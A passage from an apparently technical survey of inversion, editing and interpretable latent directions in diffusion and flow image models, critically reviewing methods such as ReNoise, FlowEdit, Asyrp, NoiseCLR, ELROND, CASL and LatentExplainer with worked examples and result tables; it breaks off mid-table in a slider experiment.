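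Another approach is to reduce the error in the reverse step itself. In the single-pixel model, DDIM inversion returned 1.21 because it used the estimate at 1.00. Repeating the step with the estimate at 1.21 gives 1.31, and another repetition gives 1.36. The error halves each time, so the values approach the correct 1.41. The repetitions may not converge if the network's estimate changes too sharply with its input.

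ReNoise, a method from 2024, refines each step in this way. It also averages several of the estimates and penalises correlations between pixels. Staniszewski and colleagues compared it with DDIM inversion on 2,000 SDXL images, and gave each method about 50 network evaluations per image:

| Method | Correlation | Reconstruction error | Match to new prompt | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
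| Original noise | 0.08 | – | 73.3 | – |
| DDIM inversion, 50 steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 69.6 | 7.2 |
| ReNoise, 50 steps, 1 refinement | 0.14 | 0.04 | 69.9 | 19.9 |
| ReNoise, 25 steps, 2 refinements | 0.14 | 0.04 | 69.7 | 15.4 |
| ReNoise, 17 steps, 3 refinements | 0.13 | 0.06 | 69.0 | 14.3 |

ReNoise reduced the correlation slightly but did not reconstruct the images any better, and it took at least twice as long. The fixed budget partly explains this, because every additional refinement leaves fewer steps. With more evaluations, ReNoise might do better than it does in the table.

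### Running a flow model backwards

A flow model's network gives a velocity, v(x, t, c), which says how the array x should change at time t under the prompt c. Sampling follows the velocity from noise to image. To invert an image, one follows it in the other direction, from t = 0 at the image towards t = 1 at the noise:

x_{k+1} = x_k + (t_{k+1} − t_k) v(x_k, t_k, c)

Undoing a sampling step exactly would require the velocity at x_{k+1}, which is the same circularity as in DDIM. If every path were a straight line followed at constant speed, the velocity would be equal at both ends of the step and the inversion would be exact. Training often aims for nearly straight paths, but they still curve. A program therefore recovers an image's code only approximately, even though the differential equation gives each image exactly one code.

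Staniszewski and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1, a large flow model. The correlation was 0.27 in the recovered noise and 0.14 in real noise, and smooth areas again had the larger error. Editing with the recovered noise instead of the original lowered the match to the new prompt from 81.5 to 56.4, a far larger drop than in SDXL.

### Editing without inversion

If the only aim is to edit a photograph, one can avoid the noise altogether. *FlowEdit*, which Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *On Exact Editing of Flow-Based Diffusion Models*, analyse and try to improve, starts from the photograph and needs two prompts, one describing the photograph and one describing the desired result. At each step, it

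1. adds fresh random noise to the photograph,
2. adds the same noise to the current version of the edit,
3. calculates the velocity of the first under the old prompt and of the second under the new prompt, and
4. moves the edit by the difference between the two velocities.

FlowEdit can change a photograph even when the two prompts are identical. The edit begins as a copy of the photograph, so the two velocities would cancel if both prompts had equal guidance, but FlowEdit applies stronger guidance to one. Li and colleagues attribute distortions in the edited images to the empty-prompt estimates, which leave a small error at each step that accumulates. They drop these estimates and split the velocity difference into a part that preserves the structure of the photograph and a part that reflects the change of prompt. They then use the photograph to correct the remaining error, and report more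 faithful edits.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing*, compared several methods on FLUX.1-dev using PIE-Bench, a set of real images with ten kinds of edit. The table gives the squared error in the parts of the image that should stay the same, and the match between the new prompt and the whole image according to CLIP, a network that compares images with text:

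| Method | Inverts the image? | Background error | Match to new prompt | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | Yes | 0.076 | 26.8 | 8 |
| RF-Solver-Edit | Yes | 0.006 | 25.7 | 16 |
| FlowEdit | No | 0.009 | 26.1 | 7 |
| Zhang and Chen | No | 0.005 | 28.6 | 186 |

Plain inversion largely replaced the background, with eight times FlowEdit's error. RF-Solver-Edit also inverts the image, but it preserved the background better than FlowEdit because it copies the model's internal values for the source image into the edit. Inversion-based editing can therefore preserve the background if the method carries over information from the photograph in addition to the recovered noise.

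Zhang and Chen's own method adjusts the array at every step to improve both the match to the prompt and the similarity to the photograph. Its high CLIP score should be read with some caution, because the method guides the edit with CLIP, which the benchmark also uses to score the result. Zhang and Chen also tested the *There and Back Again* fix, which had a background error of 0.074, hardly better than plain inversion. However, they describe it as alternating between adding noise and denoising, which is not the procedure Staniszewski and colleagues define.

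### Reproducing an image without explaining it

Recovered noise can reproduce a photograph very accurately without being an interpretable description of what it shows. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) interpolated between the noises recovered from two portraits. The intermediate images shared the overall composition and background colours, but the people in them resembled neither original. Song and colleagues had described DDIM interpolation as semantically meaningful. The two accounts may differ partly because recovered noise interpolates worse than sampled noise, but their standards also differ. A smooth series of plausible faces is meaningful in one sense, even if identity does not change gradually from one person to the other.

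The starting noise partly determines the image at the level of individual pixels. Staniszewski and colleagues took 2,000 generated images and, for each one, picked the starting noise with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance from it. With the 64 × 64 ADM model and 100 steps, this always found the right noise. When they instead picked from the noises that DDIM inversion had recovered from those same images, they found the right one only 8.6% of the time. The recovered noises lie too close to zero, so a few of them are the nearest match for many different images.

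The mapping from noise to image is also stable. Staniszewski and colleagues found that the layout produced by a given noise settles early in training and that later training mostly refines details. They cite other studies in which separately trained diffusion models, even with different architectures, turned the same noise into nearly the same image. VAE coordinates can change completely on retraining, so the noise is a much better code in this respect. It can still be uninterpretable, however, and finding a direction for "smile" or "age" in it requires further work.

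FlowEdit has the opposite limitation. The user can specify a change in words, for example by using the prompts "a brown dog" and "a black dog" to turn a brown dog black. But FlowEdit never infers a code for the photograph and draws new noise at every step, so there is no code to compare with another dog's. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to the word "black", but not where or how it represents the colour. To find that out, researchers have to look at the network's activations during denoising, such as those in h-space.

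## Finding meaningful directions in diffusion and flow models

Researchers can look for directions in a diffusion model's activations, noise estimates, weights or the text embedding it receives. They can apply a direction throughout sampling or only at certain steps.

### Shifting the narrowest layer of a U-Net

Many diffusion models use a *U-Net*, a network that shrinks the noisy image layer by layer and then enlarges it to produce the noise estimate. *H-space* consists of the activations at the narrowest layer. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) studies a face model in which the image has 196,608 numbers and the narrowest layer has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768. The network computes a new set of these activations at every denoising step.

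H-space holds only part of the information about an image, because *skip connections* carry information around the narrowest layer. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two samples and kept the noise unchanged, high-level properties such as gender switched between the samples but the backgrounds did not.

*Asyrp* (short for "asymmetric reverse process"), which Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edits images by shifting these activations while the network's weights stay frozen. Of the two uses that a DDIM step makes of the noise estimate, Asyrp changes only the first, the prediction of the clean image:

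1. Run the network on the current array x_t to get the ordinary estimate e.
2. Run it again with a shift Δh added to the h-space activations, to get a second estimate e′.
3. Predict the clean image from e′, but add noise back using e.

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} (x_t − √(1 − a_t) e′) / √a_t + √(1 − a_{t−1}) e

Using e′ in both the clean-image prediction and the returned noise would partly cancel the edit. Suppose a_t = 0.5 and a_{t−1} = 0.6, and the shift raises the noise estimate for some pixel by 0.1. Through the clean-image prediction, the shift lowers that pixel by 0.077 in the next array. If the returned noise used e′ too, it would raise the pixel by 0.063, leaving a net change of only 0.014. Haas and colleagues found that edits also work with the shift in both places. Their version is weaker than Asyrp but needs only one network run per step.

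Asyrp applies the shift in the early steps. According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), this is when the model generates high-level context. Asyrp then samples normally, adding fresh noise in the last steps to improve image quality.

A small network learns the shift from a user's text description of the attribute, training to make CLIP rate the edited image closer to that description. Each attribute needs its own network. Kwon and colleagues report that a shift has the same effect on different images, can be scaled in strength, and is consistent across steps. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that the styles of different artists form well-separated clusters in h-space at several noise levels. But separate clusters do not guarantee that an edit changes only the intended attribute. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026)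 show in *CASL* that a smile direction from Asyrp also altered identity, hairstyle and gender as its strength increased.

### Directions from the activations themselves

Asyrp can only find directions that someone has described. To find directions without a description, Haas and colleagues generated many faces, saved the h-space activations at every step and calculated the principal components for each step separately. The nth direction consists of the nth component from every step. This assumes that components with the same rank represent the same property at every step, but ranking them by variance doesn't guarantee that.

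In models of faces, the leading components changed pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the image, and longer ones degraded it. The components were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, which are less uniform than aligned portraits.

Components calculated over many faces mostly describe changes to the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, the matrix that gives how fast each value of the noise estimate changes with each h-space activation. Its leading singular vectors are the h-space directions that change the estimate most for one image at one step.

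This Jacobian would have about 6.4 billion entries, but automatic differentiation can multiply vectors by JᵀJ without storing the Jacobian itself. The method starts with random vectors and repeats this multiplication until they line up with the leading directions, which happens quickly. In the SeFa example, where the eigenvalues were 9 and 1, each multiplication would make the leading direction nine times stronger relative to the other. If the user marks a region such as the mouth, the method counts only changes inside it.

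The resulting directions opened and closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows. Each came from a single face but had a similar effect on others. The evidence consists of selected pictures, so it doesn't show how many of the directions are meaningful or how reliably they transfer.

*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) changes the noisy array x_t instead of h-space. It uses the pullback metric of the U-Net's encoding half to find the changes to x_t that most alter that half's features. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), found that different samples share directions, so a locally calculated direction can become a global one. It also reported similar behaviour in Stable Diffusion, although the later paper gave only two directions for editing faces in that model,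 according to *NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023).

With labels, a direction can simply be the average difference between activations for images with and without an attribute. Haas and colleagues needed only a few labelled examples to find a smile direction in h-space, but more than 200 to get a similar result from the starting noise. This is fairly good evidence that h-space represents smiling more simply than the noise does.

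The directions were still entangled. Adding glasses changed the CLIP score for glasses by 0.32, but it changed the score for age by 0.68 and for gender by 0.66. Haas and colleagues then removed the parts of the glasses direction that pointed along the directions for other attributes, as InterFaceGAN does. The effect on age fell to 0.13 and on gender to 0.07, while the effect on glasses rose to 0.38. But the effect on hats, which the correction should also have reduced, rose from 0.14 to 0.36, making it nearly as large as the effect on glasses.

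### Models without a narrowest layer

Diffusion transformers, including the flow model FLUX.1, keep the same number of values from layer to layer, so they have no natural equivalent of h-space, but one can use an ordinary layer instead. TIDE, a 2025 method described by He and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder (explained below) to such a layer and takes the denoising step into account. Its features help with classification, but He and colleagues think they are still mixed and give limited control.

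Both U-Nets and transformers have *self-attention* layers, in which each location of the image collects information from others. Three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, control what a location looks for, what it offers for matching, and what information it passes on. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, apply the idea behind SeFa to these matrices. They calculate the eigenvectors of

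C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

and add one of them to the features entering a self-attention layer. This requires no images, labels or training. They have tested it only on U-Nets and leave transformers to future work.

The derivation assumes that the features at each location are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is plausible when the image is still mostly noise. It also assumes that the attention weights S satisfy SᵀS = I. Since the weights at each location are non-negative and sum to 1, this is true only if every location attends to exactly one location. Real attention is usually more spread out, so the eigenvectors may not be the directions that change the layer's output most.

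The edits nevertheless preserved identity better than those of four other methods, including Asyrp. With 15 directions on 100 faces, the identity similarity between the original and edited images was 0.82, against 0.68 to 0.78 for the other methods. The edits also matched the intended change better, scoring 0.75 against 0.58 to 0.65. The method is also faster, but by how much is unclear. Anand and colleagues claim a 60% reduction in editing time, while their table gives 3 seconds against 79 for the fastest competitor, a reduction of 96%.

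### Training directions to change the noise estimate differently

Dalva and Yanardag worked with Stable Diffusion, which covers many kinds of image in one model. Their method, NoiseCLR, starts with about 100 unlabelled images from one domain, such as faces, and learns up to 100 directions. Each direction dₖ is an embedding that the network receives in place of a text prompt. Its effect on a noisy image x is the change in the noise estimate compared with the empty prompt:

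Δₖ(x) = e(x, dₖ) − e(x, ∅)

A direction should have similar effects on different images, and different directions should have different effects on the same image. NoiseCLR measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two effects. For one pair of each kind, its *contrastive loss* is

−log [exp(s_same/τ) / exp(s_different/τ)]

where s_same is the similarity when one direction acts on two images, s_different is the similarity when two directions act on one image, and τ is 0.5. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is −1.2. If they are the other way round, it is +1.2, so training favours consistent and distinct effects. The full loss sums over several pairs. To edit an image, one adds λΔₖ(x) to the noise estimate, with λ as the strength.

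NoiseCLR found directions for lipstick, moustaches, age and several artistic styles, and its face directions also worked on paintings. When 50 people rated the edits from 1 to 5, NoiseCLR scored near the middle of the scale, with 2.65 for quality and 3.05 for leaving other things unchanged. The best scores among four other methods were lower, at 2.19 and 2.73.

Some directions clearly changed more than their names suggest. Dalva and Yanardag named the directions once they were trained and used CLIP to measure their effects. The "child" direction raised CLIP's probability for "child" by 32.8 percentage points but lowered its probability for "Indian" by 37.7 points. Dalva and Yanardag attribute this to biases in Stable Diffusion. That is possible, but directions trained to be distinct can still mix factors, as they can in Voynov and Babenko's method.

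The timing of an edit also matters. Most edits begin halfway through sampling, but adding glasses requires changing the noise estimate earlier, between 90% and 80% of the maximum noise stage. Applying a direction at the wrong steps could therefore make it look useless.

### Storing a direction in the weights

*Concept Sliders* (2024) stores each direction as a small change to the network's weights, called a *LoRA adaptor*. The adaptor replaces a weight matrix W with

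W + αBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and columns and the adaptor has rank 4, B and A together contain only 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Training changes B and A and leaves W fixed. The user then sets α. A value of 0 gives the original model, and larger values give a stronger effect. The same adaptor works for any image the model generates, but the user has to choose the attribute before training.

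*SliderSpace* (2025), by some of the same researchers, also finds the attributes. It generates many images from one prompt, converts them to CLIP features, calculates the principal components, and trains an adaptor for each one. People then have to label the results.

Both methods generate images from a network with changed weights, so a slider may add an ability that the original network lacked, just as pivotal tuning lets a GAN reproduce a face it could not generate before. SliderSpace's components describe how CLIP organises the images, so they may miss a distinction that the generator makes or reflect one that the generator hardly uses.

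### Changing the embedding of one word

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, avoid CLIP's image features by working with differences between the generator's own images. To find how a model varies cats, for example, they

1. generate 10,000 images from the prompt "a picture of a cat",
2. add noise to one image and let the network predict the clean version,
3. measure the squared error between that prediction and a different image, and
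4. calculate how changing the embedding of "cat" would change the error.

This calculation, *backpropagation*, gives one gradient in the embedding space:

g = 2Jᵀ(prediction − other image)

J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the word's embedding. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes differences that the embedding cannot control. Suppose an image has three values and the embedding has two coordinates, which control the first and second values respectively. If the prediction differs from the other image by (0.5, 0, 2), the gradient is (1, 0). The large difference in the third value, which might be part of the background, does not affect the gradient.

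Repeating this for 10,000 pairs gives a collection of gradients. For large models, Skierś and colleagues calculate them only at the noisiest step, where almost nothing of the noised image remains. The prediction at that step is probably close to an average cat, so each gradient mostly reflects how the other image differs from that average.

Each gradient usually mixes several changes. One way to separate them is principal component analysis, and the other is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Its encoder turns a gradient v into a list of feature activations, and its decoder reconstructs v:

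h = TopK(W_enc(v − b)), v̂ = W_dec h + b

Here h is the list of feature activations rather than a point in h-space, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with k = 32 in ELROND. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and training adjusts the matrices and b to make v̂ close to v.

In a small example, b = 0, k = 1 and the three feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions to calculate the activations, which are 3, 4 and 5 for v = (3, 4). TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs v exactly from one feature. An SAE can have more features than dimensions, whereas this space has room for at most two principal components because they must be perpendicular. But SAEs are trained only for sparse, accurate reconstruction, so people still have to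 check whether a feature means anything.

To use a direction d, one replaces the word's embedding e with e + λd. This also works in the transformer-based flow model Flux Schnell, because it does not depend on a particular layer. The same direction can be used with other images of cats. But changing one word's embedding may alter other objects too, because embeddings depend on context.

Skierś and colleagues first tested the method on a small model of geometric shapes, where they knew which attributes varied. Squares varied only in colour, triangles in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position. The subspace that the gradients should span therefore had 3, 4 and 6 dimensions respectively, and the estimates were 3, 4 and 8. The recovered subspace covered at least 94% of the correct one for all three shapes, but for circles, 27% of the recovered subspace lay outside the correct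 one.

This is strong evidence that ELROND finds the right subspace, but not that it finds the right directions within it. Rotating a colour direction towards a size direction would leave the subspace and these scores unchanged, for the same reason that the overall distribution of rectangles could not determine the axes of their code.

On larger models, the main comparison was with SliderSpace. Skierś and colleagues used SDXL-DMD, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL that produces less varied images. They changed each prompt by a random combination of three directions and measured how closely the results matched images from the original model. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better:

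| Concept | No directions | SliderSpace | ELROND with PCA | ELROND with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.6 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| Cat | 38.8 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 19.9 |
| Dog | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.0 | 25.1 |
| Monster | 104.0 | 136.9 | 107.5 | 99.6 |
| Person | 86.9 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 38.9 |

With an SAE, ELROND does best on every concept. Skierś and colleagues attribute its advantage over SliderSpace to taking directions from the generator instead of CLIP. But when both use principal components, SliderSpace is better on cats and people. Much of the improvement may therefore come from how ELROND separates the gradients rather than from its use of the generator.

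### Connecting SAE features to named concepts

An SAE can also decompose h-space. *CASL* (He et al.) first trains an SAE on U-Net activations, treating each location in the layer as a separate input and adding a learned signal for the denoising step. The encoder works much like ELROND's, but training penalises the sum of the features' absolute activations instead of keeping a fixed number of features, so those that contribute little to the reconstruction tend towards zero.

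CASL then freezes the SAE and uses 1,000 photographs for each concept to learn a linear map from feature activations to an h-space shift. As in Asyrp, CLIP compares the edited image with a description of the concept. CASL keeps the features with the largest weights in the map and changes only those. This supervision selects features that are useful for editing a concept such as smiling, but it does not show what each feature represents on its own.

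CASL's shift depends on the current image because the method multiplies the selected features by their activations in that image. A selected feature that is inactive contributes nothing. The same concept may then require different changes in different faces or at different steps.

To score an edit, He and colleagues divide the average change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others:

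| Attribute | CASL | Asyrp | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 0.95 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.92 |

CASL has the highest ratio for all four attributes, including in comparisons with three other methods. But its standard deviations range from 0.6 to 2.3, larger than most of the gaps, so the advantage on noses and youth may be due to chance. For noses, the intended attribute changed barely more than an average unrelated one. The score also uses absolute changes, so weakening a smile counts as much as strengthening it.

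### Carrying StyleGAN's directions into h-space

Instead of searching h-space for separate factors, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, transfer them from StyleGAN. An unsupervised method proposes individual style parameters, and a vision-language model or a person keeps the meaningful ones. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The e4e encoder finds StyleGAN parameters for a photograph.
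2. StyleGAN generates two versions of the photograph, one unchanged and one with a single parameter altered.
3. The method adds the same noise to the photograph and both versions, runs them through the diffusion model's U-Net, and scales their h-space activations to length 1, which places them on a sphere.
4. It measures the arc from the unchanged version to the altered one and moves that arc to the photograph's position on the sphere, a step called *parallel transport*.
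5. A network called the Navigator learns to predict the arc from the style parameter's change, the denoising step and the photograph's activations.

Starting the arc from the unchanged version removes most of the reconstruction error. An arc from the photograph to the altered version would include everything that e4e had failed to reproduce, so it would have a direction even if the parameter had not changed.

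Moving along the sphere also keeps the length of the activations constant. An ordinary edit that adds a perpendicular shift of length 3 to activations of length 10 increases their length to 10.4. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that such changes in length disrupt the relation between the narrowest layer and the skip connections, which causes visible artefacts. They report that GeoNaviDiff produced images of higher fidelity than the methods they compared it with, and that its edits were smoother, more local, and better at changing only the chosen factor.

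A single trained Navigator works for many factors and photographs, although it predicts a different shift for each photograph and step. Sun and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it uses no attribute labels, but the factors come from StyleGAN. A successful edit therefore shows that the diffusion model's h-space can reproduce those factors, but it doesn't show that the diffusion model had separated them itself.

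### Selecting a varied set of edits

A method that returns 100 directions may return many near-duplicates. In *RankT2I*, Allada and Yanardag (2026) looked at the first few directions from NoiseCLR, which Yanardag co-developed, and found that three face directions seemed to add a green tie to a man. Their method selects text prompts for editing instead of using latent directions.

In RankT2I, a vision-language model first suggests hundreds of edits for a domain such as dresses. RankT2I then tries each edit on a few images and uses CLIP to score the edit's relevance and editability. Editability is the increase in the image's match to the prompt, multiplied by the similarity between the original and edited images. This filters out edits that the image model cannot perform. For example, one model could make a dress hot pink but not give it a tulip hem.

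The method then builds a set one prompt at a time. Besides the two scores, it rewards *coverage*, which is the sum of every candidate's similarity to its closest selected prompt. Suppose the candidates are "sunset", "dusk" and "snow", with a similarity of 0.9 between the first two and 0.3 for the other pairs. Selecting "sunset" gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2. Adding "dusk" raises it by only 0.1, while adding "snow" raises it by 0.7. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score.

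Allada and Yanardag compared RankT2I with NoiseCLR and SliderSpace, using 25 edits per method and 200 images per edit. They report that RankT2I found more diverse and interpretable edits in less time. The comparison favours RankT2I because it had already selected a diverse set, while the other two methods returned their directions unranked. Some of the measures also use CLIP, which RankT2I uses to make its selection.

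### Which factors come from the model

These methods differ in how much they reveal about the model's own organisation. People or other models supply part of the answer in most of them:

| Method | Supplied from outside | Reusable across images? | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | Description of the attribute, CLIP | Yes | Early steps |
| Principal components of h-space | Names, after discovery | Yes | Separate component for each step |
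| Jacobian of h-space | One image, names | Often, in the examples shown | Found at one step, applied at all |
| Self-attention decomposition | Names | Yes | 80% to 50% of the maximum |
| NoiseCLR | Images from one domain, names | Yes | Depends on the edit |
| Concept Sliders | Attribute | Yes | All steps with the adaptor on |
| SliderSpace | Prompt, CLIP, names | Yes | All steps with the adaptor on |
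| ELROND | Prompt and word to vary, names | Yes, for the same word | Found at the noisiest step |
| CASL | Description of the concept, CLIP | Rule yes, exact shift no | Shift varies by step |
| GeoNaviDiff | StyleGAN factors | Navigator yes, exact shift no | Shift varies by step |
| RankT2I | Prompts from a vision-language model | Prompt yes | Left to the editing model |

Asyrp finds a shift for "smiling" by searching h-space for any change that lowers a CLIP loss. The diffusion model may never use that direction when it generates smiles without the edit. A leading principal component, by contrast, describes how the activations vary between generated faces, even if a person later gives it an inaccurate name.

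But methods that start from the model can miss small factors, as SeFa missed glasses, and a description can identify these factors directly. A description can also show that the model can produce a change that none of the leading directions contains. RankT2I relies most on words, and its candidates never include an edit that the vision-language model has no phrase for.

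## Naming a direction and testing whether people understand it

With most of the methods in the previous section, a person looks at a few edited images and names the direction with a word such as "smile". The name implies that moving along the direction also changes smiling from other starting codes, always increasing it or always decreasing it, and leaves most other things unchanged. A few images are not enough to show this. A name can also come from an attribute classifier or from a *multimodal language model*, which accepts images as well as text. Whether it comes from a person, a classifier or a language model, the name may not be supported by the generator's behaviour.

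### Names from people and classifiers

People tend to name a direction after whatever stands out in the images they happen to see. *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) shows three faces that StyleGAN edited along the same "youth" direction. The first face changes only in age, but the second face's smile also changes, and the third face also loses its glasses. Someone who saw only the edits to the first face would have no reason to doubt the name.

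Their tool helps a user compare many starting codes. For a direction a of length 1, the tool first replaces each code z with z − (aᵀz)a, which removes the part of z that lies along a. It then takes equal steps along a, scores every image with a set of attribute classifiers, and fits a straight line to each attribute's scores. "Youth" is a reasonable name if the slope for age has the same sign from nearly every starting code and few other slopes differ much from zero. Using a slope to summarize an attribute assumes that its scores rise or fall steadily, so a smile that appeared halfway and faded again would get a slope of zero, just like a smile that never changed.

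Classifiers can only name a direction after an attribute they measure. If a direction widens the face and no classifier measures width, the gender classifier may respond most strongly. Jeong and colleagues therefore also compare how the generator's activations change, which can distinguish starting codes that respond differently even if their attribute scores look alike. They report that a direction found with labels and one found without them can seem to capture the same property but differ considerably in their other effects, so two directions with the same name may not be interchangeable.

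### Names from a multimodal model

Zhu, Liu and colleagues automated the naming for VAEs in *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models* (2024). They trained three kinds of VAE on each of three simple image datasets, with six coordinates per model. For every coordinate, they made a row of 11 images, asked GPT-4-vision several times what was changing, and measured how similar the answers were. If the average cosine similarity was at least 0.7434, they kept the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise the output was "No clear explanation".

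Across 54 rows, the threshold recognised those where people saw a clear pattern with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.94. The published figures work out to 49 rows with a pattern, of which the method accepted 46, and 5 without, all of which it rejected. Because so few rows lacked a pattern, and Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold on these same rows, the result is weak evidence of how often the method would reject a meaningless row from another model.

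Answers can also agree and still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In one row that passed the threshold, the orientation of a room's wall changed, but GPT-4-vision described a change in background colour. Zhu and colleagues found that the model named colour too readily and was insensitive to size, position and orientation. When several factors changed together, it usually named only one.

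Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, extended the method to diffusion models and added information about the generator to the prompt. For a disentangled VAE, LatentExplainer works as follows:

1. Move one coordinate from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5 and decode the five codes.
2. Change another coordinate and repeat, to get a second row.
3. Turn a formula for the generator's assumptions into a sentence, and add it to the question "What is the pattern of change?"
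4. Ask the multimodal model several times, and calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of answers.
5. If the average is at least 0.2617, return the answer most similar to the rest. Otherwise return "No clear explanation".

Suppose there are three answers, and the similarities are 0.8 between A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. The average is 0.5, which passes, and LatentExplainer returns B because B has the highest average similarity to the other two answers, 0.6.

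The second row is a good idea, because it gives the name a second base code to fit. The added sentence is more questionable. For a β-TCVAE, the formula states that the coordinates are independent:

p(zᵢ | zⱼ = α) = p(zᵢ | zⱼ = β)

LatentExplainer translates this formula as "These two rows of images show the same pattern of change despite other variations." But that sentence describes what the decoder does with the codes, which doesn't follow from a formula about how often they occur. In the small decoder from earlier, the two coordinates are independent under the prior, yet raising z₁ can brighten or darken the third pixel, depending on z₂. LatentExplainer's prompt therefore presents as fact the consistency that someone checking a name would want to test.

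For generators with a chosen property, such as "smile" or "young appearance", the prompt names that property. With "young appearance", the explanations of Stable Diffusion's three leading directions all mentioned youth. The directions may change how young the subject looks, or the multimodal model may have repeated the prompt. Supplying the wrong property for some of the rows would help distinguish these possibilities.

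### What the reported gains measure

Zhu and colleagues compared the explanations with descriptions by three annotators. Their main table includes *BLEU*, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a text shares with reference texts. For GPT-4o on a β-TCVAE trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, LatentExplainer raised BLEU from 11.09 to 29.93. Zhu and colleagues also removed the sentence about the generator and the agreement threshold in turn. These are some of the BLEU scores with GPT-4o, where CSVAE is a VAE with some coordinates tied to chosen properties:

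| Generator and images | GPT-4o alone | Without the added sentence | Without the threshold | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, celebrities | 11.09 | 6.14 | 21.95 | 29.93 |
| β-TCVAE, rendered 3D shapes | 5.51 | 5.41 | 16.99 | 25.40 |
| β-TCVAE, dSprites | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.16 | 12.55 |
| CSVAE with a chosen property, 3D shapes | 10.97 | 19.28 | 16.73 | 25.71 |
| Diffusion model, celebrities | 0.11 | 0.19 | 13.11 | 18.49 |
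| Stable Diffusion, celebrities | 5.79 | 5.87 | 15.01 | 18.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the added sentence, although for the CSVAE the threshold contributes more. On dSprites, BLEU is higher without the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually improve too, but by less.

The annotators saw the same images and prompts as the multimodal models, so if a prompt mentioned a smile, both had read the word before describing the pictures. Without the added sentence, GPT-4o was answering a somewhat different question from the annotators, which probably explains part of its low score. Zhu and colleagues also used the annotators' judgements to set the threshold, choosing 0.2617 because, across all the datasets, it best separated the rows in which at least two of the three annotators saw a clear pattern from the rest.

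The threshold is also lenient. LatentExplainer's published examples include 15 explanations with agreement scores, which range from 0.39 to 0.75, and only one would pass the earlier threshold of 0.7434. The two thresholds come from different models and selection rules, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

An explanation that gets the direction backwards can also score well on word overlap. Suppose the annotator writes "the face becomes younger from left to right" and the model writes "the face becomes older from left to right". The model's sentence shares 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 two-word phrases, 3 of 6 three-word phrases and 1 of 5 four-word phrases. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives exactly 0.5, or a score of 50, far above 29.93. "People look more youthful" would score zero, even though it describes the change correctly. Zhu and colleagues also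 report BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, but all its values lie between 85.7 and 93.6, so it barely separates good explanations from bad ones.

Even a perfect match with an annotator would show only that the sentence describes the rows they both saw, not that the name fits rows from new codes.

The multimodal models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes about orientation and position, but that would not remove the leading prompts or add more base codes. Some later studies of vision models that do not generate images check names in ways that could be adapted to generative models. *ConceptScope* (2025) filters the features of a sparse autoencoder before a multimodal model names them, and keeps only 3,103, about 10%. *DisParQ* (2026) picks names from a fixed vocabulary and compares them with the object or part labels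 of the image regions they describe, so the comparison can show that a name is wrong rather than just worded differently.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) comes closest to a blind test. It takes a model's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter", synthesises an image that matches the vector, and asks GPT-5 ten times what the image shows. GPT-5 doesn't receive the word, although an easier version of the question includes its category. A correct answer is good evidence for the name, but a wrong one is weaker evidence against it because the synthesis may have failed.

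### Moving sliders to reach a target

A correct name is useful only if people can do something with it, and people can understand a coordinate they have no word for. The slider experiment by Ross and colleagues, introduced at the start with curves made of a line and a wave, tests whether people understand a coordinate without requiring them to name it. Participants use the sliders to turn one output into another, and may skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

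The experiment used the curves and dSprites, with five coordinates in every model. Besides the autoencoder and the model disentangled by construction (the "ground truth"), it included an ordinary VAE. Fifteen people per dataset worked with all three models:

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
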